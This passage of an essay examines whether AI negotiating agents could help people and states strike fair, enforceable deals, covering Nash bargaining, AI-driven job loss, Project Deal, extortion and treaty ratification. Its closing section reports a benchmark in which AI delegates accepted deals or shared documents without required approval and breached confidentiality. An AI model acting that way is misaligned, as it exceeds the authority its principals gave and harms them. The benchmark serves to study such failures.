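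Cheap AI arbitration would make it practical to enforce many small promises, because a customer who would never hire a $2,000 lawyer to recover $300 from a builder might well pay $5 for arbitration. The arbitrator has to be neutral and able to judge conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. Forethought thinks AI cannot yet meet either requirement well enough when the stakes are high. Courts would also have to recognise the arbitrator's decisions whenever money held in escrow didn't cover the loss, which leaves open the question of who would enforce a ruling against a state.

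The sketch closest to Acemoglu's problem is structured transparency, in which AI checks whether public institutions are telling the truth. An institution would regularly deposit its internal records in a secure system. AI would compare them with the institution's public statements and report contradictions without publishing the records. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that such checks might have prevented.

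An institution that wants to deceive the public can withhold incriminating records or use AI to alter them. It may also oppose a law that would force it to hand them over. Forethought suggests starting with oversight bodies that already have legal access to the data they need. Even then, someone else has to act on what the AI finds.

### Cartels and coups

Tools that make promises credible also work for harmful promises. One of the three sellers who made $100 each by fixing a price of $15 could secretly charge a cent less, take all the customers and make almost $300. If each seller first leaves a $250 deposit with an AI arbitrator that reliably spots price cuts, a cheater would lose more in the deposit than it gained in profit, as with the arms treaty.

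Coup plotters have a similar difficulty, since an officer who moves first may be shot if no one joins him. An assurance contract could keep every name secret until 200 officers had signed. It would work just as well for citizens planning to protest against a dictator. Assadi notes that people have mostly used a related technology, decentralised escrow, for ransomware and other business that legitimate banks won't handle.

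Forethought acknowledges that its proposed tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. It expects people to build the tools anyway because they are so useful, but thinks careful developers can influence which versions arrive first. It therefore calls for "defense-favoured" versions, which help society resist harmful groups more than they help those groups. It thinks some tools, such as open systems that help a group reach a decision, have low potential for misuse, but it isn't yet confident about which designs are best.

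Confidential monitoring may be the hardest tool to restrict to legitimate agreements, because arms treaties need it and cartels would benefit from it too. A government could license auditors and forbid them to monitor illegal agreements, but a cartel could use an unlicensed auditor. Tools for finding partners and forming large coalitions probably help the public most, because members of small groups can already find each other. Tools for enforcing secret agreements are more useful to cartels and plotters, whose main weakness is that they can't trust one another.

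## Whether the agreements are fair or only confirm existing power

An agreement can benefit and bind both sides yet still be unfair to one of them. Suppose a thief steals a bicycle worth $200 to its owner and $60 to him, then offers to sell it back for $130. Each would gain $70 from the sale, so it is a Pareto improvement, and a loyal delegate might well advise the owner to accept. The sale is still unjust, because she would be paying for her own bicycle.

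The sale looks good only compared with the situation the thief created. Most bargains start from positions that are harder to judge. A worker with no savings and a state with a small army both bargain from weakness, though perhaps nobody robbed them. The political philosopher John Rawls thought a fair agreement between free and equal people had to remove the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes the rule Rawls rejected: "To persons according to their threat advantage".

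Unfair agreements can still prevent extinction, so the objection matters most to anyone who expects AI bargaining to produce a good outcome for people in general.

### How the fallback sets the split

The standard account of how two parties divide a gain comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, supposed that both parties are perfectly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Call what they get from a deal x and y, and what they would get without one d1 and d2. These last two are their disagreement points, or fallbacks. Nash concluded that the parties would choose the deal that maximises

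(x − d1)(y − d2)

He derived this from a few conditions. The parties never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a list, they would still choose it if some of the other options were removed. The units for measuring each party's satisfaction don't affect which deal they choose.

To prove the result, Nash measured each party's satisfaction from its fallback and chose the units so that the deal with the largest product was worth 1 to each. No available deal can then have a total above 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the first one, and its product would be above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the highest total is 2. The parties would have to choose the deal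 worth 1 to each from that larger set, and they would still choose it when only the real options remained.

Suppose two parties can share $100 if they agree. Without a deal, the first would get $40 and the second $10. A 65/35 split gives each of them $25 more than its fallback, and 25 times 25 is 625. At 60/40 or 70/30 the product is only 600. When the parties are dividing money, each simply gets its fallback plus half of what is left, so the first party gets

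x = 50 + (d1 − d2)/2

If the second party's fallback drops from $10 to nothing, there is $60 to share on top of the fallbacks, so the split becomes 70/30. The second party gets $5 less, although the total is still $100 and its delegate is as good as before. The parties still gain equally over their fallbacks, which is fair in one sense, but the rule takes those fallbacks as given.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applied Nash's bargaining rule to two groups racing to build an AI that would let the winner decide the future. One group, the ecologists, wants to preserve wild ecosystems. The other wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that eliminates most of their habitats. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth nothing, so the expected value of fighting equals each side's percentage chance of winning. Both can do better by compromising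 because the ecologists may care more about large animals than about insects, and the other side could concentrate on the species the ecologists would miss least.

In one of Tomasik's examples, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. The compromise is worth about 88 to them and 34 to the animal welfare group, compared with the 80 and 20 they could expect without a deal. If the groups had equal chances, the same method would give the ecologists about 63 and the animal welfare group about 61. Tomasik concluded that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". He also thought that a movement with room to grow should not settle too early for too little. By the same reasoning, people who expect to become weaker should make their deals soon.

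### People whose work loses its value

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that most people will be in that position. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think AI will give states and companies less reason to look after people. For instance, Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers free meals and laundry to stop rivals from hiring them, and would have less reason to do so if AI did the work.

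To see how this affects a bargain, suppose a company and a worker can make $100 a day together, while the company could make $40 without the worker and the worker could earn $10 elsewhere. The table shows how their bargain changes as AI improves.

| Stage | Company's fallback | Worker's fallback | Company's share | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40 | $10 | $65 | $35 |
| AI takes the worker's other jobs | $40 | $0 | $70 | $30 |
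| AI also does most of this job | $90 | $0 | $95 | $5 |
| AI does all of this job | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Once the worker has no other income, their share is half of whatever they add to the company's output. Even if AI raised the total to $10,000 a day, the worker would still get only $5 if the company could make $9,990 alone. A cleverer delegate would not help much, because the rule already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly.

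Drago and Laine also use the comparison with oil-dependent states, and expect AI's effect to be stronger because it will keep improving and cannot run out. But countries with similar resources have treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head, and each was ruled by a single autocrat throughout. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

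Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog, who think credible threats of revolt have pushed some autocrats, including Oman's, to build welfare states. In Nash's terms, a possible revolt lowers the ruler's fallback. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI, because rulers could spot nearly all serious threats and might use cheap autonomous drones to defeat an uprising. They think democracy is probably necessary. Norway, a democracy, has an oil fund that now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

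Voting can change the last row of the table. Suppose parliament taxes the company $30 a day and pays the money to the worker whether or not the two make a deal. The company's fallback becomes $70 and the worker's becomes $30. The worker gets $30, all of it from the vote, since there is nothing left to bargain over. Drago and Laine worry that competition between countries would discourage such taxes, because a country that taxed its AI industry heavily might fall behind the others.

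### Who holds the right to begin with

In the earlier example, a factory gained $4 million from emissions that cost each of 10,000 residents $500. When the law let it pollute, the residents could pay it to stop. If they all take part and split the $1 million net gain from stopping equally with the factory, as Nash's rule predicts, they pay $4.5 million, or $450 each, and the emissions stop.

If the factory instead needs the residents' permission to emit, the residents want at least $5 million and the factory can offer at most $4 million, so there is no deal and the emissions still stop. The air is equally clean in both cases, but when the right belongs to the residents, each resident is $450 richer and the factory is $4.5 million poorer.

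Krier concedes that this initial allocation is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and let democratic politics change them. He thinks AI agents could make these rights easier to see, contest and renegotiate, though he describes existing democratic systems as slow and captured. Starting from existing rights avoids having to settle every claim again, but it also keeps many of the inherited advantages that Rawls wanted a fair agreement to remove.

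Who holds the right at the start can also change how much the factory pollutes. Suppose the 10,000 residents are poor, so each could pay only $100 for clean air but would want $1,000 to give it up. If the factory holds the right, the residents can raise at most $1 million, which is too little to stop it from polluting. If the residents hold the right, they want $10 million, which is more than the factory will pay, so it stops. Coase's result, that bargaining leads to the same outcome whoever holds the right, fails here because what people will pay depends on what they own.

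Krier accepts this too. He adds that people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, a bias economists call the endowment effect. He leaves open whether an agent should correct for this bias or represent its user faithfully, including the bias.

One of his own examples is a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. Suppose clean water is worth $6,000 to the farmer in an ordinary year, and permission to pollute it is worth $4,000 to the factory, so they have no reason to trade. Then a debt comes due, nobody will lend to the farmer, and the farmer would accept as little as $2,000. If they agree on a price halfway between $2,000 and $4,000, the farmer gets $3,000 for water that would ordinarily be worth $6,000 to them.

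Banning the sale would protect the water, but the farmer might then lose the farm. A loan would be better, and a loyal delegate could be good at finding one. The loan would help more than getting another few hundred dollars from the factory, because the farmer would no longer need to sell.

Poverty can also reduce someone's share directly. Suppose a rich person and a poor person can split $100, but neither gets anything without a deal. The rich person values each dollar about equally, while the first few dollars matter most to the poor person. If the poor person's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money, Nash's rule gives the poor person about $33 and the rich person about $67. The poor person settles for less because ending up with nothing would be much worse for them.

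### When one side has the better negotiator

Nash assumed that both parties bargain equally well. In Project Deal, Anthropic tested what happens when they don't. In December 2025 it gave 69 employees in San Francisco a $100 budget each. Claude interviewed each of them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Their agents then traded for a week in a Slack marketplace without checking back with them.

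Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and the participants did not know which until the end. In that market, which was all-Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

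The results, which Anthropic published in April 2026, favoured people with the stronger model, Opus, who completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Someone who sold one item and bought another with Haiku therefore did about $5 worse than with Opus, on goods with an average price of about $20 and a median of $12. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

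Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not make up for this. Some participants did so, but it had no statistically significant effect on what they paid or, after adjusting for their higher asking prices, on what they received.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Averages near the middle could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven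 about a third of the time.

This weakens Krier's expectation that users will abandon agents that serve them badly. However, the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and they may have cared more about getting something they liked than about a few dollars. The finding may not hold for a house sale, where the same percentage would be worth thousands and buyers have more reason to look closely at the price. But house buyers also don't see what three other agents would have paid.

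### Threats

Nash's 1950 paper also assumed that neither party could affect the other without its consent. In practice, people can threaten each other, and Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to include threats. In the $100 example, where the fallbacks were $40 and $10, suppose the first party commits to doing $20 of damage to the second if they don't reach a deal. The second party's fallback falls to −$10, and the split moves from 65/35 to 75/25, so the first party gains $10 without carrying out the threat.

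If carrying out the threat would cost the first party $6, its fallback would drop to $34 and it would get $72. The first party would still gain from making the threat, because carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself. If it could do $70 of damage at no cost to itself, threatening to do so would get it the whole $100.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that groups with different moral views can often gain from trade. For example, a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay the majority to treat them better. Digital minds with no delegate of their own would have to rely on such buyers. But the minority's concern also makes it vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not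 he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the best moral views may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Threats that are carried out might be worse. If harm weighed 50 times as much as the good the same resources could do, using 2 per cent of resources to carry out threats would outweigh all the good done with the other 98 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats, and that there is little public writing on them, partly because learning about the topic can make threats more likely.

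The coordination technology that makes promises binding could also make threats credible. Alice's delegate could write code that automatically carries out her threat unless Bob pays. Bob could order his delegate never to give in to extortion, which would deter Alice if she learned of the order before committing herself. If both have already committed, the animals suffer and Alice gets nothing.

Within a country, the law can ban and punish extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think it is obvious that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that such a system would last. No court could enforce such a ban on rival great powers.

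### Better agents and larger coalitions

Krier's main answer to inequality is to give everyone an agent. Governments or charities could provide basic agents to people on low incomes, much as courts provide public defenders. He also suggests vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, with generous credits for healthcare, education and democratic decisions, but not for disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. Another option is to give each person a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like.

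How much a good agent helps depends on what its user can still bargain for. In the example of the company and the worker, suppose a poor agent wins the worker a fifth of the gain from a deal, while a good one wins half. Before AI, the gain is $50 a day, and the good agent gets the worker $35 instead of $20. Once AI does most of the job, the gain is $10, and the good agent gets the worker $5 instead of $2. When AI does the whole job, there is no gain to share, so even a good agent gets the worker nothing.

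When AI does most of the job, an income from outside the bargain would help the worker much more than a better agent could. If the state taxed the company $20 a day and gave the money to the worker, the worker would end up with $25 instead of $5. No agent could get the worker more than $10 by bargaining alone. An allowance of computing power might work like an income if people could rent it out, and that income might matter more to them than the agents they could run with the allowance.

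The quality of a free AI agent matters too. Every participant in Project Deal had an agent, but those with the weaker model still lost money. If a household lost $2.50 on each of 200 trades a year, it would be $500 worse off. Many of those losses would come from small everyday deals, where Krier's subsidies would be least generous.

Weak people can also bargain together, as the 10,000 residents do in Krier's example. The economists Ray and Vohra (2024) extended Nash's rule to bargains in which some members could break away together. In their account, a coalition's threat to leave sets a minimum for what its members must get but does not raise their share the way a better fallback would.

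Suppose an owner and two workers can share $90, and each gets nothing if all the talks fail. Nash's rule gives them $30 each. If the two workers could leave and make $50 together, the split stays the same, because they already get $60. If they could make $70, the owner has to leave them at least $70 and keeps at most $20. Uniting helps the workers in this case only if they can make more than $60 without the owner.

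Large groups can also threaten to strike, but the dock workers lost that threat once machines ran the port. Coalitions of people who hold rights are more durable. Suppose the factory could gain $6 million from its emissions but needed the residents' permission. If the residents' agents bargained together, they could expect about $5.5 million, or $550 for each resident, who would suffer $500 of harm. Without the right to refuse, the residents would have nothing to sell, however well they organised. They might then do better to use their numbers to elect a council that would give them that right.

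### Spreading power widely

The most ambitious reply is that spreading power widely could make bargains much better for everyone in them, as well as fairer. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Nobody values such a thing enough to pay for it alone, but each person may be glad to contribute if everyone else does.

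In one example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and cares almost nothing for other people's copies. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they all agree to use their galaxies for the shared good, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which they value 1,000 times as much.

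The gain depends on how many people share the power. If only 100 people owned the same million galaxies, each would have 10,000. Filling those with copies would be worth 10 million to each owner, while a million galaxies of the shared good would be worth only 1 million, so they would have no reason to agree. In this example, the deal benefits the owners only when more than 1,000 people share the galaxies equally.

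Forethought also works through a case with $100 trillion of wealth and 10 billion people. Each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what they spend on ordinary needs, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| How people spend $100 trillion | One person owns everything | Equal shares, no coordination | Equal shares, full coordination |
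|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary needs | $400 | $4 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Copies of themselves | Nearly everything | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Shared good | $0 | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505, but it also gives each of them a strong reason to cheat. Someone who spent $9,900 on copies instead of contributing it would gain almost 250 points and lose a tiny fraction of a point. The factory's neighbours had the same incentive to let others pay.

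MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor at first hoped that people with superintelligent help could fund shared goods through voluntary contracts, but now think this is surprisingly hard. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing a shared good, so that nobody could expect them to pay for it. The three are most optimistic about wide ownership combined with a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. Krier, by contrast, hopes that bargaining agents will make much compulsion unnecessary.

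The result also depends on what people want. Some people give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good the money does, so coordination would not change how much they give. In other cases, spreading wealth reduces spending on shared goods. Suppose everyone wants $1 million of private goods and would give away anything beyond that. A dictator with $100 trillion would give away almost all of it, while 10 billion people with $10,000 each would give nothing.

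People might also coordinate on the wrong things. If a nationalist values a benefit to their own country 100 times as much as an equal benefit to the world, they would rather coordinate with 1 billion fellow citizens than with 10 billion people. A group might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. Shared values can also attract extortionists, who could threaten a whole group with something all its members hate.

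Even where the argument works, it gives a powerful person little reason to share power. In the galaxy example, anyone who already owned more than 1,000 of the million galaxies would rather fill them with copies than join the deal. The argument could persuade people writing a constitution before they know who will own what, but someone who already owns half the galaxies would lose a great deal by accepting it.

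Forethought describes one way to persuade such a dictator to fund the shared good. Under a disputed theory of rational choice, people should treat their own decision as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will decide. A dictator who funded the good would expect huge numbers of others to do the same, and would value what they created. That would make the sacrifice worthwhile without any treaty or tax, but only if the dictator accepted the theory and believed that many such minds existed.

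## Whether people will authorise the compromises

An AI delegate can find a treaty that would make its principal better off and draft it so that no party gains by cheating, but the principal can still refuse to sign. A delegate that signed anyway would no longer be loyal. The optimistic argument therefore depends on people accepting the deals their AIs recommend, which often means settling for less than they wanted with someone they distrust.

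### Treaties that must also pass at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A government bargains with other governments at one table, and at the other with the legislators, ministries, industries and voters who can block the result at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would pass at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

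Suppose states A and B want to stop racing and only have to settle how many inspections a year each will allow. A's leaders worry most about cheating, so they want at least 40. B's leaders worry most about espionage, so they will accept at most 70. A's legislature would insist on a higher minimum than its leaders, and B's would insist on a lower maximum.

| Who has to agree | A's side accepts | B's side accepts | Possible deals |
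|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders only | 40 or more | 70 or fewer | 40 to 70 |
| Leaders and A's legislature | 60 or more | 70 or fewer | 60 to 70 |
| Leaders and both legislatures | 60 or more | 50 or fewer | None |

A's strict legislature narrows the range of possible deals, but A's side likes all those that remain. Putnam credited the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a negotiator constrained at home can get better terms abroad. If both sides are constrained, there may be no deal at all. Delegates who serve the two leaders could agree in seconds on 55 inspections, and both legislatures would reject the deal.

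The need for domestic approval seems to have limited what the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on in 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Kennedy administration doubted that the Senate would accept fewer. Nikita Khrushchev offered three and said he had struggled to persuade his own ministers to accept even that. The two countries settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests and required no inspections, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

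An AI delegate could help by consulting legislators' own AIs to find out which terms can pass before it offers anything, so that its government is less likely to sign a treaty it can't get approved. But the treaty could still fail if too few legislators follow their advisers. Suppose each of 100 senators has an independent 70 per cent chance of following an adviser who recommends the treaty. The chance that at least 67 vote for it is about 78 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance, it falls to about 9 per cent. Real senators vote in blocs, so a few party leaders may decide the matter, but a small change in how far they trust their advisers could still defeat a treaty.

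Shulman's argument that only a handful of governments have to agree leaves out the people inside each government who can block a deal. An autocrat needs the consent of fewer such people, but this also means fewer people can stop the autocrat from breaking the treaty later.

### Offers from the wrong person

People also judge a proposal by who makes it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Lee Ross, 1995) describes a Cold War survey that asked Americans about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Among those told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90 per cent said it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

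Ross called this "reactive devaluation". It also happens merely because a side has made an offer. Stanford students who wanted their university to sell its investments linked to apartheid South Africa compared two plans, one to sell some shares immediately and one to sell everything later if apartheid had not ended by a deadline. When students heard that Stanford was about to adopt the deadline plan, 85 per cent thought immediate sales were the bigger concession, but only 40 per cent did when they heard that it was about to sell some shares immediately.

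Some suspicion makes sense, because a rival that proposes a plan presumably expects to gain from it. But the rival's gain is no reason to reject a deal that can benefit both sides. A loyal adviser could look for a hidden catch and show its principal the terms before revealing who wrote them. The 80 per cent figure suggests that a neutral author would remove most of the penalty. An AI mediator might be neutral enough for two neighbours, but officials in Beijing and Washington are unlikely to consider an AI made by a company from the other's country neutral.

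### Things people refuse to trade

Coase's bargains work because everything in them has a price. The farmer will leave a field idle for anything over $2. But people hold some things sacred, meaning they won't trade them for money, and an offer to pay can make them angrier.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, presented peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person considered a deal that gave up something many on their side held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some saw only that compromise. Others saw it with material benefits added, or with the other side also giving up something it held sacred. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefits increased support for violent opposition to the deal, and the other side's symbolic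 sacrifice reduced it.

Technology can become sacred too. In *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*, Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found that a small but politically significant minority of Iranians regarded nuclear energy as sacred. Offering them economic rewards for giving it up made them angrier and more opposed to the deal.

In the race between A and B, B could give A 2 points to hold back, and both would be better off than if A raced alone. But if enough of A's citizens see leadership in AI as their nation's destiny, the offer might make the treaty harder to pass. A delegate that has learned only what its principal would pay for things will miss this. A better delegate would look for a concession in which B gives up something its own people hold sacred. B's people would also have to authorise that, so the concession that wins over A's public may be the hardest one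 for B's leaders to get approved at home.

### Leaders who gain while others pay

The leaders discussed so far have wanted a good deal for their countries. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli analysed leaders who take a larger share of the gains from war than of the costs.

Suppose a war would cost A 30, with an even chance of taking 40 from B or losing 40 to it. On average A loses 30. Its leader, however, would personally collect a tenth of any winnings and bear only a hundredth of the losses and costs. The leader can expect to gain 2 from winning and lose 0.2 from defeat and 0.3 from the cost of fighting, for a net gain of 1.5. If B faces the same costs, it would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. But if the leader gets only a hundredth of any money paid to A's treasury, B would have to pay more than 150 to change the leader's mind. A secret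 payment of 2 to the leader would be enough, but it would be a bribe.

Jackson and Morelli showed that when leaders are unbiased and the parties can enforce a peace treaty, some payment between the countries always prevents war, but that no payment does if the leaders are biased enough. They also found that a country may benefit from choosing a somewhat biased leader, because the other side then has to offer more. A government could get the same advantage by ordering its AI delegate to bargain as if war would harm the country less than it really would.

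An adviser loyal to A's leader would recommend the war, and one loyal to A's people would oppose it but have no power to stop it. Better advice would therefore not help unless the war also endangered the leader. If the war had a 5 per cent chance of killing the leader, and the leader valued their own life at 100, the expected gain of 1.5 would become a loss of 3.5. Shulman's argument depends on leaders facing this kind of personal risk, because he expects AI advisers to warn them about their own deaths.

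Bad wars can have motives other than greed. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes decision-makers who act against their people's interests because they believe in a noble cause or are afraid of seeming unpatriotic. The post treats these motives as a contributing cause of wars, not a full explanation. A leader who believes in a noble cause may hear an accurate estimate of the death toll and still think the war is worth fighting.

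### Whether an honest warning would be enough

In the 2025 discussions of gradual disempowerment, Greenblatt and other optimists thought self-interest would make people listen. One participant asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was going hungry while the state spent money on AI projects that helped nobody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson added that a danger that builds slowly gives people time to understand it and use powerful AI against it, whereas in a coup powerful people or AIs would be pushing hard to bring the danger about.

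A critic replied that an honest AI advising a government to stop and cooperate with its rivals would also have to be extremely persuasive, and the government would have to be willing to listen. The critic's examples were climate policy and the Trump administration's tariffs, which went ahead despite expert advice against them. The critic also doubted that Claude, Anthropic's AI, would ever suggest a pause to Anthropic's leaders. That example now looks weaker, because Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, regardless of what Claude had told him.

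One of the optimists answered that if coordination were as hard as the critic thought, the world's prosperity would be hard to explain. This is a fair point about ordinary commerce, where courts enforce contracts and a bad deal ruins only a few people, but it applies less to a treaty between great powers.

Another critic shared Critch's worry that companies whose people stop to think would lose to those that leave decisions to AI. Greenblatt replied that people could let loyal AIs run things and still ask them, now and then, whether they were about to lose control. That seems enough for a shareholder who wants to keep control of a company, but it isn't enough for a treaty, because both governments have to listen to their AIs at about the same time.

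A separate problem, which Kulveit jokes about, is that an AI might refuse to help reform the government because that would break the law. Most reforms that an arms treaty needs are legal, at least in a democracy, and an AI that won't help overthrow a government could still help draft a bill or organise a petition. A refusal to break the law matters more where campaigning for reform is a crime, or where the government can rewrite the rules that its citizens' AI advisers have to follow.

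Both sides rely on analogies with earlier dangers. The optimists' best example is the avoidance of nuclear war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several leaders have had the chance and some have had a reason. But the same leaders kept building the weapons, and by 1986, decades after both superpowers knew that a war could destroy them, there were about 70,000 warheads. Fear of death held leaders back from using the weapons far more than from building them, and the treaty that people want for AI would mostly limit what states build.

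Critics cite climate change. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990. One optimist in the 2025 discussions thought the panel's reports were much less dire than the critics claimed. If so, governments may have ignored a moderate warning rather than a desperate one. Governments can act quickly on scientific advice when it is cheap to follow. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, they agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy it, and manufacturers soon had affordable substitutes.

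How leaders see the danger from AI will probably depend on whether it arrives suddenly or gradually. Launching a missile is a single act with an obvious result. If each new AI model adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, there is never a day when a leader must choose between making a deal and catastrophe. After 20 such models, the total risk is about 10 per cent. An honest adviser should present that total, but a leader deciding whether to approve one more model before an election may still prefer to consider only the half point it adds.

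### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People may accept a deal more readily if they never have to approve its details, but they would first have to hand over the decision. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how willing people are to do that by having 243 of them play a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player started with coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, which the other two could accept or decline. The researchers could calculate the largest possible total gain from trading.

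Each person played three games with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and afterwards they said which kind they would want if they played again.

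| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Used it for at least one offer | Change in the group's gain, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 72% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 62% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – | – |

Groups without AI captured about 54 per cent of the possible gain. Only access to the delegate seemed to raise this noticeably, to about 62 per cent, yet fewer than one player in five wanted a delegate again. The evidence for this increase is weak. Its p-value was 0.033, but correcting for the three comparisons raised it to 0.10, above the usual threshold. The figure for groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

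Zhu and colleagues think people made the AI's good suggestions worse. Players who used the adviser to make an offer changed its suggestion 29 per cent of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Only 31 per cent of players who consulted the coach about their own offer changed the offer. Those who consulted it about whether to accept someone else's offer kept their first decision 96 per cent of the time.

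However, the AI-assisted offers that other players accepted were worth almost as much in the adviser games (3.20 points per trade) as in the delegate games (3.29), and there were about as many of them. The difference was larger for trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 points in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' bolder offers improved the whole market, though they accept that stronger players may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate. The time limit also mattered, because players had 60 seconds for each turn and the AI took more than 10 of them, which left little time to read its advice.

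Players did not know that the AI traded better than the average person, so their preference for control was not necessarily a mistake. One said the adviser helped while leaving them "full control". Another wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". People might delegate more after seeing a good record. However, the players had only a small bonus at stake, and they would probably be more careful with a country's defences.

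Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI's move goes ahead unless its user stops it within a set time. Technical changes to the main ship-safety treaty already follow a similar rule, taking effect on a fixed date unless enough countries object. This works partly because few voters care about lifeboat specifications. A limit on a country's most powerful AI would attract far more attention, and a legislature that had lost its vote on such limits would probably demand that vote back.

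### Delegates that go beyond their authority

Someone who delegates also has to trust the AI to check with them when it should. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. It tests whether AI agents meet duties that the law imposes on human agents, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within the authority they have been given.

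Each agent works with two limits. If you ask an AI to sell your bicycle, for example, it may accept $200 or more without asking, must check with you about offers between $150 and $200, and must never go below $150. In 30 per cent of the scenarios, the principal raises the lower limit halfway through, for instance to $170, and an agent that then sells for $160 has broken its instructions. In 10 per cent, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away. To count as a "faithful success", an agent has to reach the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

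Liu tested 17 models whose developers had released them for anyone to run. Their rate of faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. Depending on the model, they accepted a deal or shared a document without the approval they needed between 2 and 23 per cent of the time. Across all the models, 48 per cent of the agreements breached at least one duty. A simple program with fixed rules for when to ask and what to keep secret achieved faithful success 92 per cent of the time, so the task was achievable, though Liu wrote those rules knowing how the scenarios worked.

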